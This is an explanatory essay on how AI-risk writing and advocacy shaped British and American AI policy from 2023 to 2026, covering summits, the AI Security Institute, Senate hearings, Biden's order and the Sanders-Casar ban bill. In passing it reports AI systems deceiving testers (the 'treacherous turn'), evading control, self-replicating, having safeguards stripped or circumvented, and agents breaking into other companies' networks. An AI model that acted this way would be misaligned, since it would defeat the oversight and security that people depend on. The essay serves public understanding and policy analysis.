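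The companies did not invent the fear that Sunak responded to. Bostrom and Ord had been writing about it for years, and Hogarth attacked the laboratories in his essay. The critics have a stronger case about the remedy, which was about as mild as a company afraid of regulation could have wanted. Sunak said in October that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write laws for something they didn't yet understand. He got promises of early access to new models, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found few details about how this would work.

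### The Seoul promises

Britain and South Korea held a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to do the following:

1. Decide in advance which risks from its models would be intolerable, and at what level.
2. Test its models against those thresholds before and during training and before release.
3. Refuse to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them.

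The third promise is the nearest any official process came to the pause that Hogarth and Musk had called for, but it was voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. Similar policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had published in 2023 were a more direct source for the promise than the letters were.

The companies were supposed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but several missed the deadline. A year later Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what its competitors did. Hogarth had written in 2023 that Anthropic took safety more seriously than most but was "locked in the same race".

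### From losing control to misuse

The institute grew out of Hogarth's taskforce, and he stayed on as chair. In his essay, he had most feared a machine beyond human control. Five months later, in September 2023, his priorities had narrowed, and he told TIME that the taskforce would first address near-term risks, such as AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or design dangerous germs.

One reason is that misuse is easier to test. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers can ask a model about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives expert help with the harmless virus could also give it with the dangerous one. Experts can then judge whether the answers would work. Nobody has an equally good test for whether a future model would act against its developers. The difficulty is Bostrom's treacherous turn, since a clever enough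 system would behave well during the test.

The government also had less access than it wanted. It first asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, which would have let it inspect the models much more closely. The companies refused, partly because other governments might then demand the same. Officials dropped the request and later admitted privately that it had been a mistake. They agreed to test the models on the companies' computers, and the companies promised not to keep logs of the tests. Some researchers had feared that a company watching the tests could train its model to pass them.

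By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release. In a joint test with its American counterpart, it found the safeguards on a version of Anthropic's Claude could be "routinely circumvented". But it often kept its results private, and it did not say whether companies had acted on them. Irving said the science was not good enough to "confidently rule out all risks".

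The institute always did some research on loss of control. From the beginning, it tested whether models could escape their makers' control, act on their own over many steps and speed up AI research. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so the change narrowed its work on present-day harms more than its work on loss of control. That July it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, a field Hogarth had found short of people.

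As these ideas became policy, the proposed remedy changed more than the view of the threat. Hogarth had wanted to outlaw private attempts to build God-like AI, but the body he went on to chair could not compel a company to hand over a model or delay its release. In 2026 the institute was testing whether the newest models could break into simulated company networks and publishing how far they got, while companies continued to build more capable models.

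## What shaped the American hearings and orders of 2023?

American officials heard much the same warnings as their British counterparts in 2023, and that October President Biden signed the most wide-ranging order on AI any president had issued. People have credited a Tom Cruise film and a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma" with a part in these events. There is good evidence that Biden saw the film and that a senator repeated the talk inaccurately. But the details of the American measures came mostly from companies and policy specialists, and few of the measures have lasted.

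### The talk

Tristan Harris, who had worked on design ethics at Google, and Aza Raskin, a designer, founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit best known for the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. They gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma" in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Some of the audience came from the technology industry. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the speakers, and Harris thought he could see a co-founder of Siri in the room, according to the transcript in The Singju Post.

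Harris and Raskin based their argument on three rules. A new technology creates new responsibilities, a technology that gives people power starts a race, and a race that nobody coordinates ends in tragedy. Social media companies had raced for people's attention, and by the time legislators noticed the damage, society depended on the products. Harris and Raskin thought companies were now doing the same with chatbots, releasing them before anyone knew what they could do. One slide showed that Facebook had taken four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT had taken two months.

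They said explicitly that they had not come to talk about a superintelligence that kills everyone. Their examples were closer to home:

- Criminals could copy a voice from three seconds of audio and use it to deceive a parent.
- A chatbot could find a weakness in an email server's code and write a program to exploit it.
- Snapchat's new chatbot was encouraging when Raskin, posing as a 13-year-old, described a trip with a man 18 years older.
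- Political campaigns could automate persuasion, so that 2024 would be "the last human election" and later ones would go to whoever had more computing power.

The first three were real or soon became so. The fourth was wrong about 2024 and the period just after, since people still ran the campaigns and the side with more computing power had no obvious advantage. Some of the science was also weaker than the presentation suggested. Harris and Raskin said that language models had reached the level of a nine-year-old at working out what other people are thinking, but the psychologist Tomer Ullman had shown three weeks earlier that small changes to the test questions made a model fail them.

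Harris and Raskin wanted to slow the public release of large models but not the research, to make companies show that their products were safe, and to hold those companies liable for damage. These proposals were much more modest than the pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter demanded later that month.

### "It decided to teach itself"

On 26 March, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut posted on Twitter that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry, adding, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* cites an anonymous source with close knowledge of the matter who said the post came from Harris and Raskin's presentation. The post's wording supports that account. The Center for Humane Technology dates its public video of the talk to 5 April, ten days after the post, so Murphy or his staff probably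 saw a private showing.

Researchers corrected him within hours. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told him that "every sentence is incorrect", and the linguist Emily Bender explained the mistakes to Gizmodo (2023).

| | Harris and Raskin | Murphy | The researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the model learned | Models "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry" | It "taught itself to do advanced chemistry" | "It is given vast amounts of text by humans" (Mitchell) |
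| Whether it chose to | The models are not "agentic" and have no goals of their own | "It decided to teach itself" | "ChatGPT doesn't decide anything" (Mitchell) |
| How the public got access | Companies "shipped that ability to over 100 million people" | It "made its knowledge available to anyone who asked" | "OpenAI put that kind of interface on it" (Bender) |

Murphy's worst mistake, which did not come from Harris, was to say that the chatbot had decided to learn chemistry and to share what it learned. Harris had said that he was not describing machines with minds, and he blamed companies for releasing the chemistry knowledge. But a listener could easily take "taught themselves" to mean that the chatbot had chosen to learn, and Raskin had also called it a "little alien".

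Murphy was right that nobody had programmed ChatGPT to do chemistry. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text, the text included a lot of chemistry, and the model got better at chemistry because that improved its predictions. Its makers did not know in advance exactly what it would be able to do. So Mitchell went too far in rejecting every sentence of his statement, although she was right about how the training worked.

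Calling ChatGPT's chemistry "advanced" was an exaggeration in March 2023. In one test, the model behind the free version correctly answered 10 percent of the problems about salts and none of those about titration, a standard school exercise. Harris may have had in mind a paper that Kevin Jablonka and colleagues had released in February, in which a related model matched or beat specialised programs at predicting the properties of chemicals. Jablonka's team had first trained that model on examples of the task, so it had not silently taught itself.

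Companies had also been looking into the subject. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, had been testing early versions of GPT-4 for OpenAI since September 2022, according to the University of Rochester. He told the *Financial Times* that he had used it to identify a compound that could serve as a chemical weapon, after connecting it to scientific papers and a directory of suppliers. Harris was therefore right to worry about what such models might soon do, but wrong to suggest that ChatGPT could already enable anyone to make nerve gas with supplies from a hardware shop.

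Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, thought Murphy was sincere but had fallen for an "organized campaign of fear-mongering". He told VentureBeat that somebody was putting on a "show-and-tell" with deepfakes in Washington and San Francisco, and that it distracted officials from harms such as tax audits that fell disproportionately on Black people. Harris and Raskin said in San Francisco that they were trying to persuade influential people, but most of what they showed was real, so their talk wasn't disinformation.

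Senator Chris Murphy answered that it was easy to "terminology shame" politicians and that his premise was right. He made that premise more specific in a June 2025 essay released by his office, which predicted "massive and devastating" job losses and called it a fraud to say that regulation would hand victory to China. He wrote that if America did not protect its economy and culture, it would "rot from the inside out" and China would pass it. Harris had made nearly the same argument in the talk, saying that reckless releases would break up American society and were "the things that make us lose to China".

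Murphy's views were closer to the talk's in 2025 than they had been two weeks after it. He may have reached them independently, because by then he was citing his own meetings with executives, all of whom he said had admitted to building a machine they could not understand or control. He also had a political reason to keep raising the issue. He told Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, that taking the threat to jobs seriously would be "good politics" for whichever party did it.

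### Half of AI researchers

Harris opened the talk by saying that half of AI researchers believed there was a 10 percent or greater chance of human extinction "from our inability to control AI". He asked his listeners whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. This opening spread more widely than any other part of the talk, although the talk was not supposed to be about extinction.

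The number comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a small research project led by Katja Grace, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two large machine-learning conferences. It got 738 replies, a response rate of 17 percent. Three of the survey's questions concerned extinction, but each person received only a random selection of the questions. The table gives the writer Mathias Sundin's count of the answers.

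| What the survey asked about | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that machines better than people at every task turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" in the long run | 559 | 5% |
| The chance that advances in AI cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | 149 | 5% |
| The chance that people's inability to control AI causes either of these | 162 | 10% |

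Harris used the third question. Sundin (2023) found in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that 81 of the 162 respondents had answered 10 percent or more. He objected that 162 out of 4,271 was a response rate of only 4 percent, and that Harris had picked the question with the highest answer.

Sundin's first objection is mistaken. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that few people answered each question because the survey showed it only to a small, randomly chosen group, and almost nobody skipped a question they saw. The smaller group does make the result less precise. Even if the 162 were a perfect random sample of the field, the true share could easily be anywhere from 42 to 58 percent.

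His second objection is better, but it weakens Harris's claim less than it seems to. The third question describes one way of reaching the outcome in the second, so its probability can't be higher, yet its median answer was twice as high. AI Impacts suggests that this was noise, because different people answered the two questions, or that a specific story sounds more likely than a general one. But on the main question, which had the most answers and a median of 5 percent, 48 percent of people gave a chance of at least 10 percent, so Harris could have used that question and truthfully said "nearly half".

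He also left out "disempowerment", so he counted people who feared that humanity would permanently lose power as if they all expected extinction. He did not mention that respondents to the main question gave, on average, a 24 percent chance of an extremely good outcome and a 14 percent chance of an extremely bad one. A plane lands within hours, but the survey set no deadline, and its respondents did not expect an even chance of machines that could do every task until 2059. Sundin compared the question to asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet.

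Later surveys have mostly confirmed the number, though answers vary with the question. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, and between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of something as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Those who had hardly thought about the subject gave a median of 5 percent, the same as everyone else, so activists among the respondents do not explain the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the questions. A University College London survey of 4,260 researchers found more optimism, with 54 percent seeing more benefits than risks and only 9 percent seeing the reverse (Tech Brew, 2025). The two results are compatible, since a researcher can expect AI to do much more good than harm and still fear a 10 percent chance of disaster.

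New versions of the figure keep appearing, and people could misquote them in the same way. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction.

Officials seem to have used Harris's statistic much less than journalists did. AI Impacts' list of notable citations, kept up to May 2023, has ten entries. Nine are in newspapers, magazines or podcasts, and none is an official document. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, writing in *The New York Times* with Harris and Raskin, attributed the figure to more than 700 academics, although only 162 had answered the question.

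Harris was one of several guests who met Biden in San Francisco on 20 June. Two days later, in Connecticut Public's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023), an interviewer read the statistic back to him and asked whether he was part of the 50 percent. He avoided the question. He also said that he had focused on "truth, trust and democracy" with the president. There is no good evidence that the statistic led to any American law or order.

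### Stuart Russell in the Senate

Senators also heard about extinction in other ways. On 16 May, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on technology, opened a hearing by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by a clone of his voice (The Washington Times, 2023). He then quoted Sam Altman's 2015 blog post warning about superhuman machine intelligence, and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman had meant extinction, but he talked about jobs without correcting the senator.

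The clearest proposal of the day was an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Altman and senators from both parties supported it, according to ITIF's *Washington Confronts a New AI Fight* (2023). IBM's witness preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

Stuart Russell testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July, with Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that the danger comes from the way engineers usually build AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a capable machine may sacrifice that thing, and will resist anyone who tries to interfere. Russell proposes building machines that try to satisfy people's preferences but are uncertain what those are, and have to learn them from people's behaviour.

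He shows why the uncertainty matters with an example about an off switch. A robot could book a hotel for its owner but doesn't know how much she would like it. It estimates that the value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60.

1. If the robot books the hotel at once, the average value is +10.
2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
3. If it proposes the booking and lets her switch it off, she stops the 40 percent of bookings that she would dislike. The other 60 percent are worth +30 on average, so the proposal is worth 0.6 × 30, or +18.

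The robot does best by letting its owner control the switch. A robot that was certain of her wishes would gain nothing from asking. The result depends on the owner making good decisions and on the robot never becoming wrongly certain of her wishes, and both are hard to guarantee.

Much of Russell's testimony came straight from his book. He repeated Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect machines to take control, and his own joke that humanity had responded like an office worker with an automatic reply. To explain why companies would find it so hard to stop, he again estimated the value of general AI, this time at $14 quadrillion instead of the book's $13.5 quadrillion. The overlap is strong documentary evidence that the book's ideas reached the hearing, although Russell brought them there himself.

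His requests to the senators differed from the book's main proposal. He asked for a regulator, a right to know whether one is talking to a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and an obligation to shut down and recall any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers. He had good reason to change the emphasis, because legislators can forbid certain behaviour but can't order companies to use a method that does not yet work. Nobody had built powerful AI in the way he recommended, and companies were training language models to imitate human text, which leaves even their makers unsure what objectives the models have learned.

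The theory itself had considerable support among AI researchers. AI Impacts had given respondents to its 2022 survey a summary of Russell's argument, and 58 percent called the problem very important or among the most important in AI. Only 4 percent said it was not a real problem.

GZERO Media's *AI comes to Capitol Hill* reported that in September Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley published an outline of an AI law. Under it, AI companies would register with an independent oversight body and lose a legal shield that protects websites from lawsuits. Russell may have strengthened the senators' resolve, but licensing had been proposed ten weeks before he spoke. The outline had no rule about shutting down systems that copy themselves, and Congress did not pass the law.

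### Promises and forums

Four days before Russell testified, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models before release, with help from outsiders, for risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models copying themselves. They also promised to protect their models from theft, share information about dangers, and develop ways to mark AI-generated images and audio.

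Books about superintelligence had long described machines that copy themselves to escape control, but a more recent source was a test of GPT-4. OpenAI had let an outside group test whether the model could replicate itself, and had published the result in March. The negotiations also had a political origin in early May, when Vice President Kamala Harris and, briefly, Biden met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and urged caution, as described in Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks*. The White House got promises quickly because it mostly asked for things the companies were already doing or had said they would do.

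The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. At the first, which Kang called part of a crash course for Congress, Elon Musk warned of risks to civilisation and Mark Zuckerberg praised open AI systems. Tristan Harris told the forum that for $800 his team had stripped the safeguards from one of Zuckerberg's open models, which then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that people could find such instructions on the internet. Outside the room, Harris repeated his third rule, telling a Fox Business reporter that the AI race would end in tragedy if Washington did nothing (*Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*).

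Schumer devoted one whole forum to "doomsday scenarios", so the authors and their allies had a hearing. He and three colleagues published the resulting "roadmap" in May 2024. They wanted the government to work up to spending $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, and they left most questions about regulation to the Senate's committees.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. The Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. He saw it at Camp David, where Reagan had watched *WarGames* forty years before. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if the president had not already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" after the film.

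Reed's remark is first-hand evidence that the film made an impression, but it opened on 12 July, only nine days before the White House announced that it was already working on an order, so it had little time to influence the decision to write one. Reed also told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog and had been alarmed by programs that copy a voice from three seconds of sound. At the signing, Biden said that he had watched a fake of himself and wondered when he had said that. Harris and Raskin had also cited the three-second figure, but newspapers had reported it in January, when Microsoft announced a program that could copy a voice from that much sound.

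By then Biden had also received months of briefings from scientists, executives and campaigners. NBC News reported that Barack Obama had advised the White House for about five months at Biden's request and had spoken to technology companies. In 2016 Obama had worried less about superintelligence than about someone using AI to obtain nuclear codes. He mentioned nuclear codes again in his statement on Biden's order, along with new strains of smallpox.

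| Influence | Evidence that it reached Biden | Closest part of the order |
|---|---|---|
| *Mission: Impossible* | First-hand, from Reed | Reports on models that might evade human control |
| Fake voices and pictures | First-hand, from Reed and Biden | Guidance on labelling AI-made content |
| Tristan Harris | First-hand that they met, but only Harris describes the effect | No close match: the order did not make companies liable |
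| Joy Buolamwini, at the same meeting | First-hand that they met | Sections on discrimination in policing, housing and benefits |
| Obama | First-hand, from Obama | Measures on biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| The July commitments | Documentary trace | Sharing the results of safety tests |

The strongest provision relied on a Cold War law on defence production. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which was more than anyone was known to have used, had to tell the government and hand over its safety test results. The order defined the models of concern as those that could help people without expertise make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

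That last phrase is almost word for word from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung and colleagues at research institutes and AI companies had published in July, though it also resembles the film's villain and Bostrom's treacherous turn. The paper also listed weapons and cyberattacks among its dangers. The order did not mention extinction, and no popular work left as clear a trace in its text as the paper did. This fits John Kingdon's view that specialists supply the details once politicians have become interested. The film and the deepfakes may have made Biden more impatient, but his staff could not have learned from either how to define a dangerous model.

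Some people also link Harris to the order on generative AI that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed on 6 September 2023. Newsom had attended the San Francisco meeting in June, so he had heard at least some of Harris's case. The only other evidence for a link is the timing. Newsom told state agencies to study the benefits and risks of generative AI, write rules for buying it, try it out and train their staff. Harris had asked for companies to release AI more slowly, but Newsom's order did nothing to slow them. Newsom also had reason to take up the subject without hearing Harris, because most of the leading AI companies are based in California.

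### What is left of the measures

- President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The duty to report large training runs ended with it.
- The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within the national standards agency to test models, survived. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it more to do on national security and competition.
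- Nobody formally cancelled the July commitments, but nobody enforces them either. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies that had signed by then on what they had publicly disclosed, and the average was only about half marks. On protecting models from theft, most scored zero.
- Schumer's forums did not lead to a general law on AI, and Congress has not created the licensing agency that Altman, Russell, Blumenthal and Hawley all supported.
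- Newsom's order led to rules for state purchases in 2024. Trump has since signed an order to discourage states from regulating AI, and among the senators trying to reverse it is Murphy, who introduced a bill to do so with Brian Schatz of Hawaii.

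## What did If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies change in Washington and London?

None of the American measures of 2023 would have stopped anyone from building a superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning it, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, and supporters of a ban also had a bill in Britain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had called for a ban a year earlier in their bestseller, but Sanders and Casar gave other reasons for their proposal, above all AI agents that had broken into other companies' computers that summer. The clearest use of the book in Congress was by a member who had been worried about superintelligence since 2007.

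### The argument and the treaty

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2024 MIRI moved most of its effort from technical research to persuading the public and governments, because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025 and reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Its argument has four steps:

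1. Engineers don't write a modern AI system line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can read its goals off the numbers.
2. Training rewards success at hard tasks, and a system that pursues goals stubbornly succeeds more often. So training tends to produce systems that act as if they want things.
3. What they want won't be what their makers intended. Evolution "trained" people to seek out high-energy food, and people invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
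4. A machine much smarter than people would have its own uses for the materials and energy that keep them alive, and would win any conflict over them. Nobody can predict which moves a chess program will play against a beginner, but anyone can predict who will win.

Bostrom had made the fourth step in 2014. The first two are newer because they describe how companies have built AI since then. Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty is also new. Toby Ord had put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, while they think extinction will follow if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

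Much depends on the third step, and on whether people get a second try. Developers who see a weak system pursue the wrong goal can correct it and apply what they learn to the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that these lessons come from systems too weak to overpower people, and that the first system strong enough to do so will be in a situation no earlier one was in. That is a good reason to distrust tests, but it doesn't prove that every attempt must fail. The reviewer Clara Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares don't fully explain their premises.

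*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a treaty among all the major powers. Governments would gather the most advanced chips in places that inspectors could watch, and the book suggests making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 anywhere else. Publishing research on more efficient AI methods would also be illegal. If a country built a secret data centre and ignored warnings, the others would have to be willing to destroy it, even at the risk of war. MIRI later drafted such an agreement that would limit training to 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of the figure above which Biden's order had only required companies to report, and it would rule out models like the ones people already use.

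### A book for politicians to hold up

Yudkowsky and Soares thought officials would act if they understood the danger. In *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the book's website, they call the lack of understanding the "major impediment" and give examples of politicians who had already grasped the danger. The publisher also collected endorsements that might matter in Washington, including one from Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, recommended the book although he doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction.

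The politicians' statements on the book's website are evidence against the book's influence, because they were all made by the summer of 2025, before the book went on sale. One of the politicians, Bernie Sanders, told an interviewer that very knowledgeable people feared losing control of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares acknowledged that the world had made headway in the few months since the book went to print.

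Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, gave the book its best moment in Congress when he held up a copy at a hearing and recommended it. He said that AI companies weren't really focused on the issue it raised, and that the title told people everything. Supporters had hoped the book would be something that people in power could point to in this way.

But Sherman was already persuaded. In a 2007 speech, he called "engineered intelligence" a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. He cited experts who had told a House committee that a computer would exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years, and said intelligent computers would help people build even more intelligent ones. He also answered the objection that a machine in a box can't hurt anyone, saying that some people would sell it hands "in return for a good stock tip".

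There is therefore clear documentary evidence that Sherman used the book to support a view he had held for 18 years. People in Yudkowsky's circle had missed an opportunity, because for most of those years they had ruled out political advocacy and never looked for allies in Congress, so they were astonished to discover his speech.

### *AI 2027* and the vice president

*AI 2027*, a free online story, had reached a more senior reader five months before the book came out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 because he doubted it would act responsibly, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. In the story, China steals one of the models. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that their newest system is deceiving them, and a small committee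 must decide whether to keep using it.

The story has two endings. In one, the committee carries on because China is only months behind, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone. In the other, the committee goes back to a weaker system whose reasoning people can follow, and humanity survives with a handful of people in charge.

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The fictional committee in *AI 2027* reasons the same way in the ending where everyone dies.

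Vance had understood the dilemma, but there is no sign that it changed his mind about what to do. That February he had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and in July the administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race".

### The statement of October 2025

The text most clearly traceable in a bill was a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, published on 22 October 2025. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but also Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser; Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince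 Harry.

Five months later, on 25 March, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of large data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and electricity bills. Its opening findings quote the call for a prohibition, a long passage from the 2023 letter, and Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes people out. They don't mention *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or its authors.

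Sanders quotes Elon Musk's old line about "summoning the demon" and his 2018 remark that AI is "far more dangerous than nukes". Musk had made the same comparison in 2014, in a tweet recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so the remark is at most a faint trace of the book's influence.

Most of the findings are about other things, though. Six of the ten warnings in the first list concern work, from Amazon's warehouses to office jobs, and only Hinton's is purely about extinction. Yet the remedy happens to be closer to the one in the book than anything Sanders proposed later. Data centres are large, hot and easy to find, so officials could enforce a limit without knowing what the machines inside could do. Sanders also proposed banning exports of chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

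### A ban with a definition problem

Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and published the bill on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to want an outright ban. The table compares the bill with the two earlier proposals.

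| | The book | The October statement | The Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Large training runs and research on better methods | Work on superintelligence | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI temporarily |
| How officials would recognise it | By counting chips | Left open | By judging what a system can do |
| What would end the ban | No date or test | Scientific consensus and public support | Nothing for superintelligence, new safety rules for the rest |
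| Who would enforce it | An alliance of governments, by force if necessary | Left open | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence and the courts |

According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and prison terms would resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Developers of other advanced systems would have to send the department their plans before starting and get its approval before release.

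The weak point is the definition of superintelligence. In their public summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" people's across a broad range of tasks, if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Bostrom had defined the term much more narrowly. Most researchers call a system that only matches people artificial general intelligence, and a lawyer could argue that the leading models of 2026 already meet Sanders and Casar's definition.

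Casar also pointed to a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Models already deceive people in some tests, so this part of the ban could also cover products already on the market. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but the courts or the new department would have to decide its limits.

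Yudkowsky and Soares would count chips because they don't think anyone can tell in advance which training run will produce the dangerous system. A machine capable of overthrowing a government would also have every reason to hide that ability from the department's testers. Sanders and Casar give the department the duty to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence", but if the book is right, officials would arrive too late to do that.

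An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, applied to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update reported that it would cover incidents of "scheming behavior" as well as loss of control. According to Congress Docket's summary, it also defined artificial superintelligence in terms of long-term autonomy and superhuman performance. The book probably did not prompt the bill, which appeared only 13 days later, too short a time to draft one. The two senators had been working on AI legislation since 2023, and researchers had been using the word "scheming" for years.

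Opponents attacked the idea of a ban more than its wording. Daniel Castro, the president of the think tank ITIF (2026), called it "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical breakthroughs and cheaper goods. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs, so they disagree mainly about whether these require systems as capable as those Casar wants to ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' fear, praised them but wanted "a more measured approach".

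Some employees of the companies went further than Steinhauser. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". His view of how likely disaster is comes close to that of Yudkowsky and Soares.

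### Testing the causes by date

Several events in 2026 could have led to the bill, but some happened too late to explain the announcement on 3 September.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Sanders travels to California to question AI leaders |
| 25 March | He introduces the data centre bill |
| 29 April | He holds a public panel on extinction with American and Chinese researchers |
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke into other companies' systems |
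| Early August | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies ask for help to "deliberately pace" AI |
| 10 August | Sanders asks three companies to pause |
| 3 September | He and Casar announce the ban |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon makes public his resignation from Anthropic |
| 16 September | Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra brief senators |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar publish the bill |

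Coxon's warning had by far the biggest audience, but it came five days after the ban. He wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

The briefing also came too late to have prompted the bill, though what Cotra and the others told senators may help it win votes. Cotra, an independent researcher, had investigated how OpenAI's agents got out. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted that Sanders had invited no one from the leading AI companies, whereas Chuck Schumer had filled his 2023 forums with executives.

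The agents' break-ins fit much better. Sanders (2026) opened his August letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with the break-ins and with news that scientists had used AI to create new viruses. He also cited a warning from "the top scientists at the companies you lead", who wanted a way to pause AI worldwide. This was probably the statement by the 1,100 employees, so one warning from inside the companies did reach him in time. He then quoted promises to stop, made by Anthropic in 2023 and by Meta and OpenAI in 2025. He ended by saying that if the companies took no action, "my colleagues and I in the U.S. Senate will". The announcement 24 days later repeats nearly all of this. Common Dreams also described the bill as a response to the companies' security lapses.

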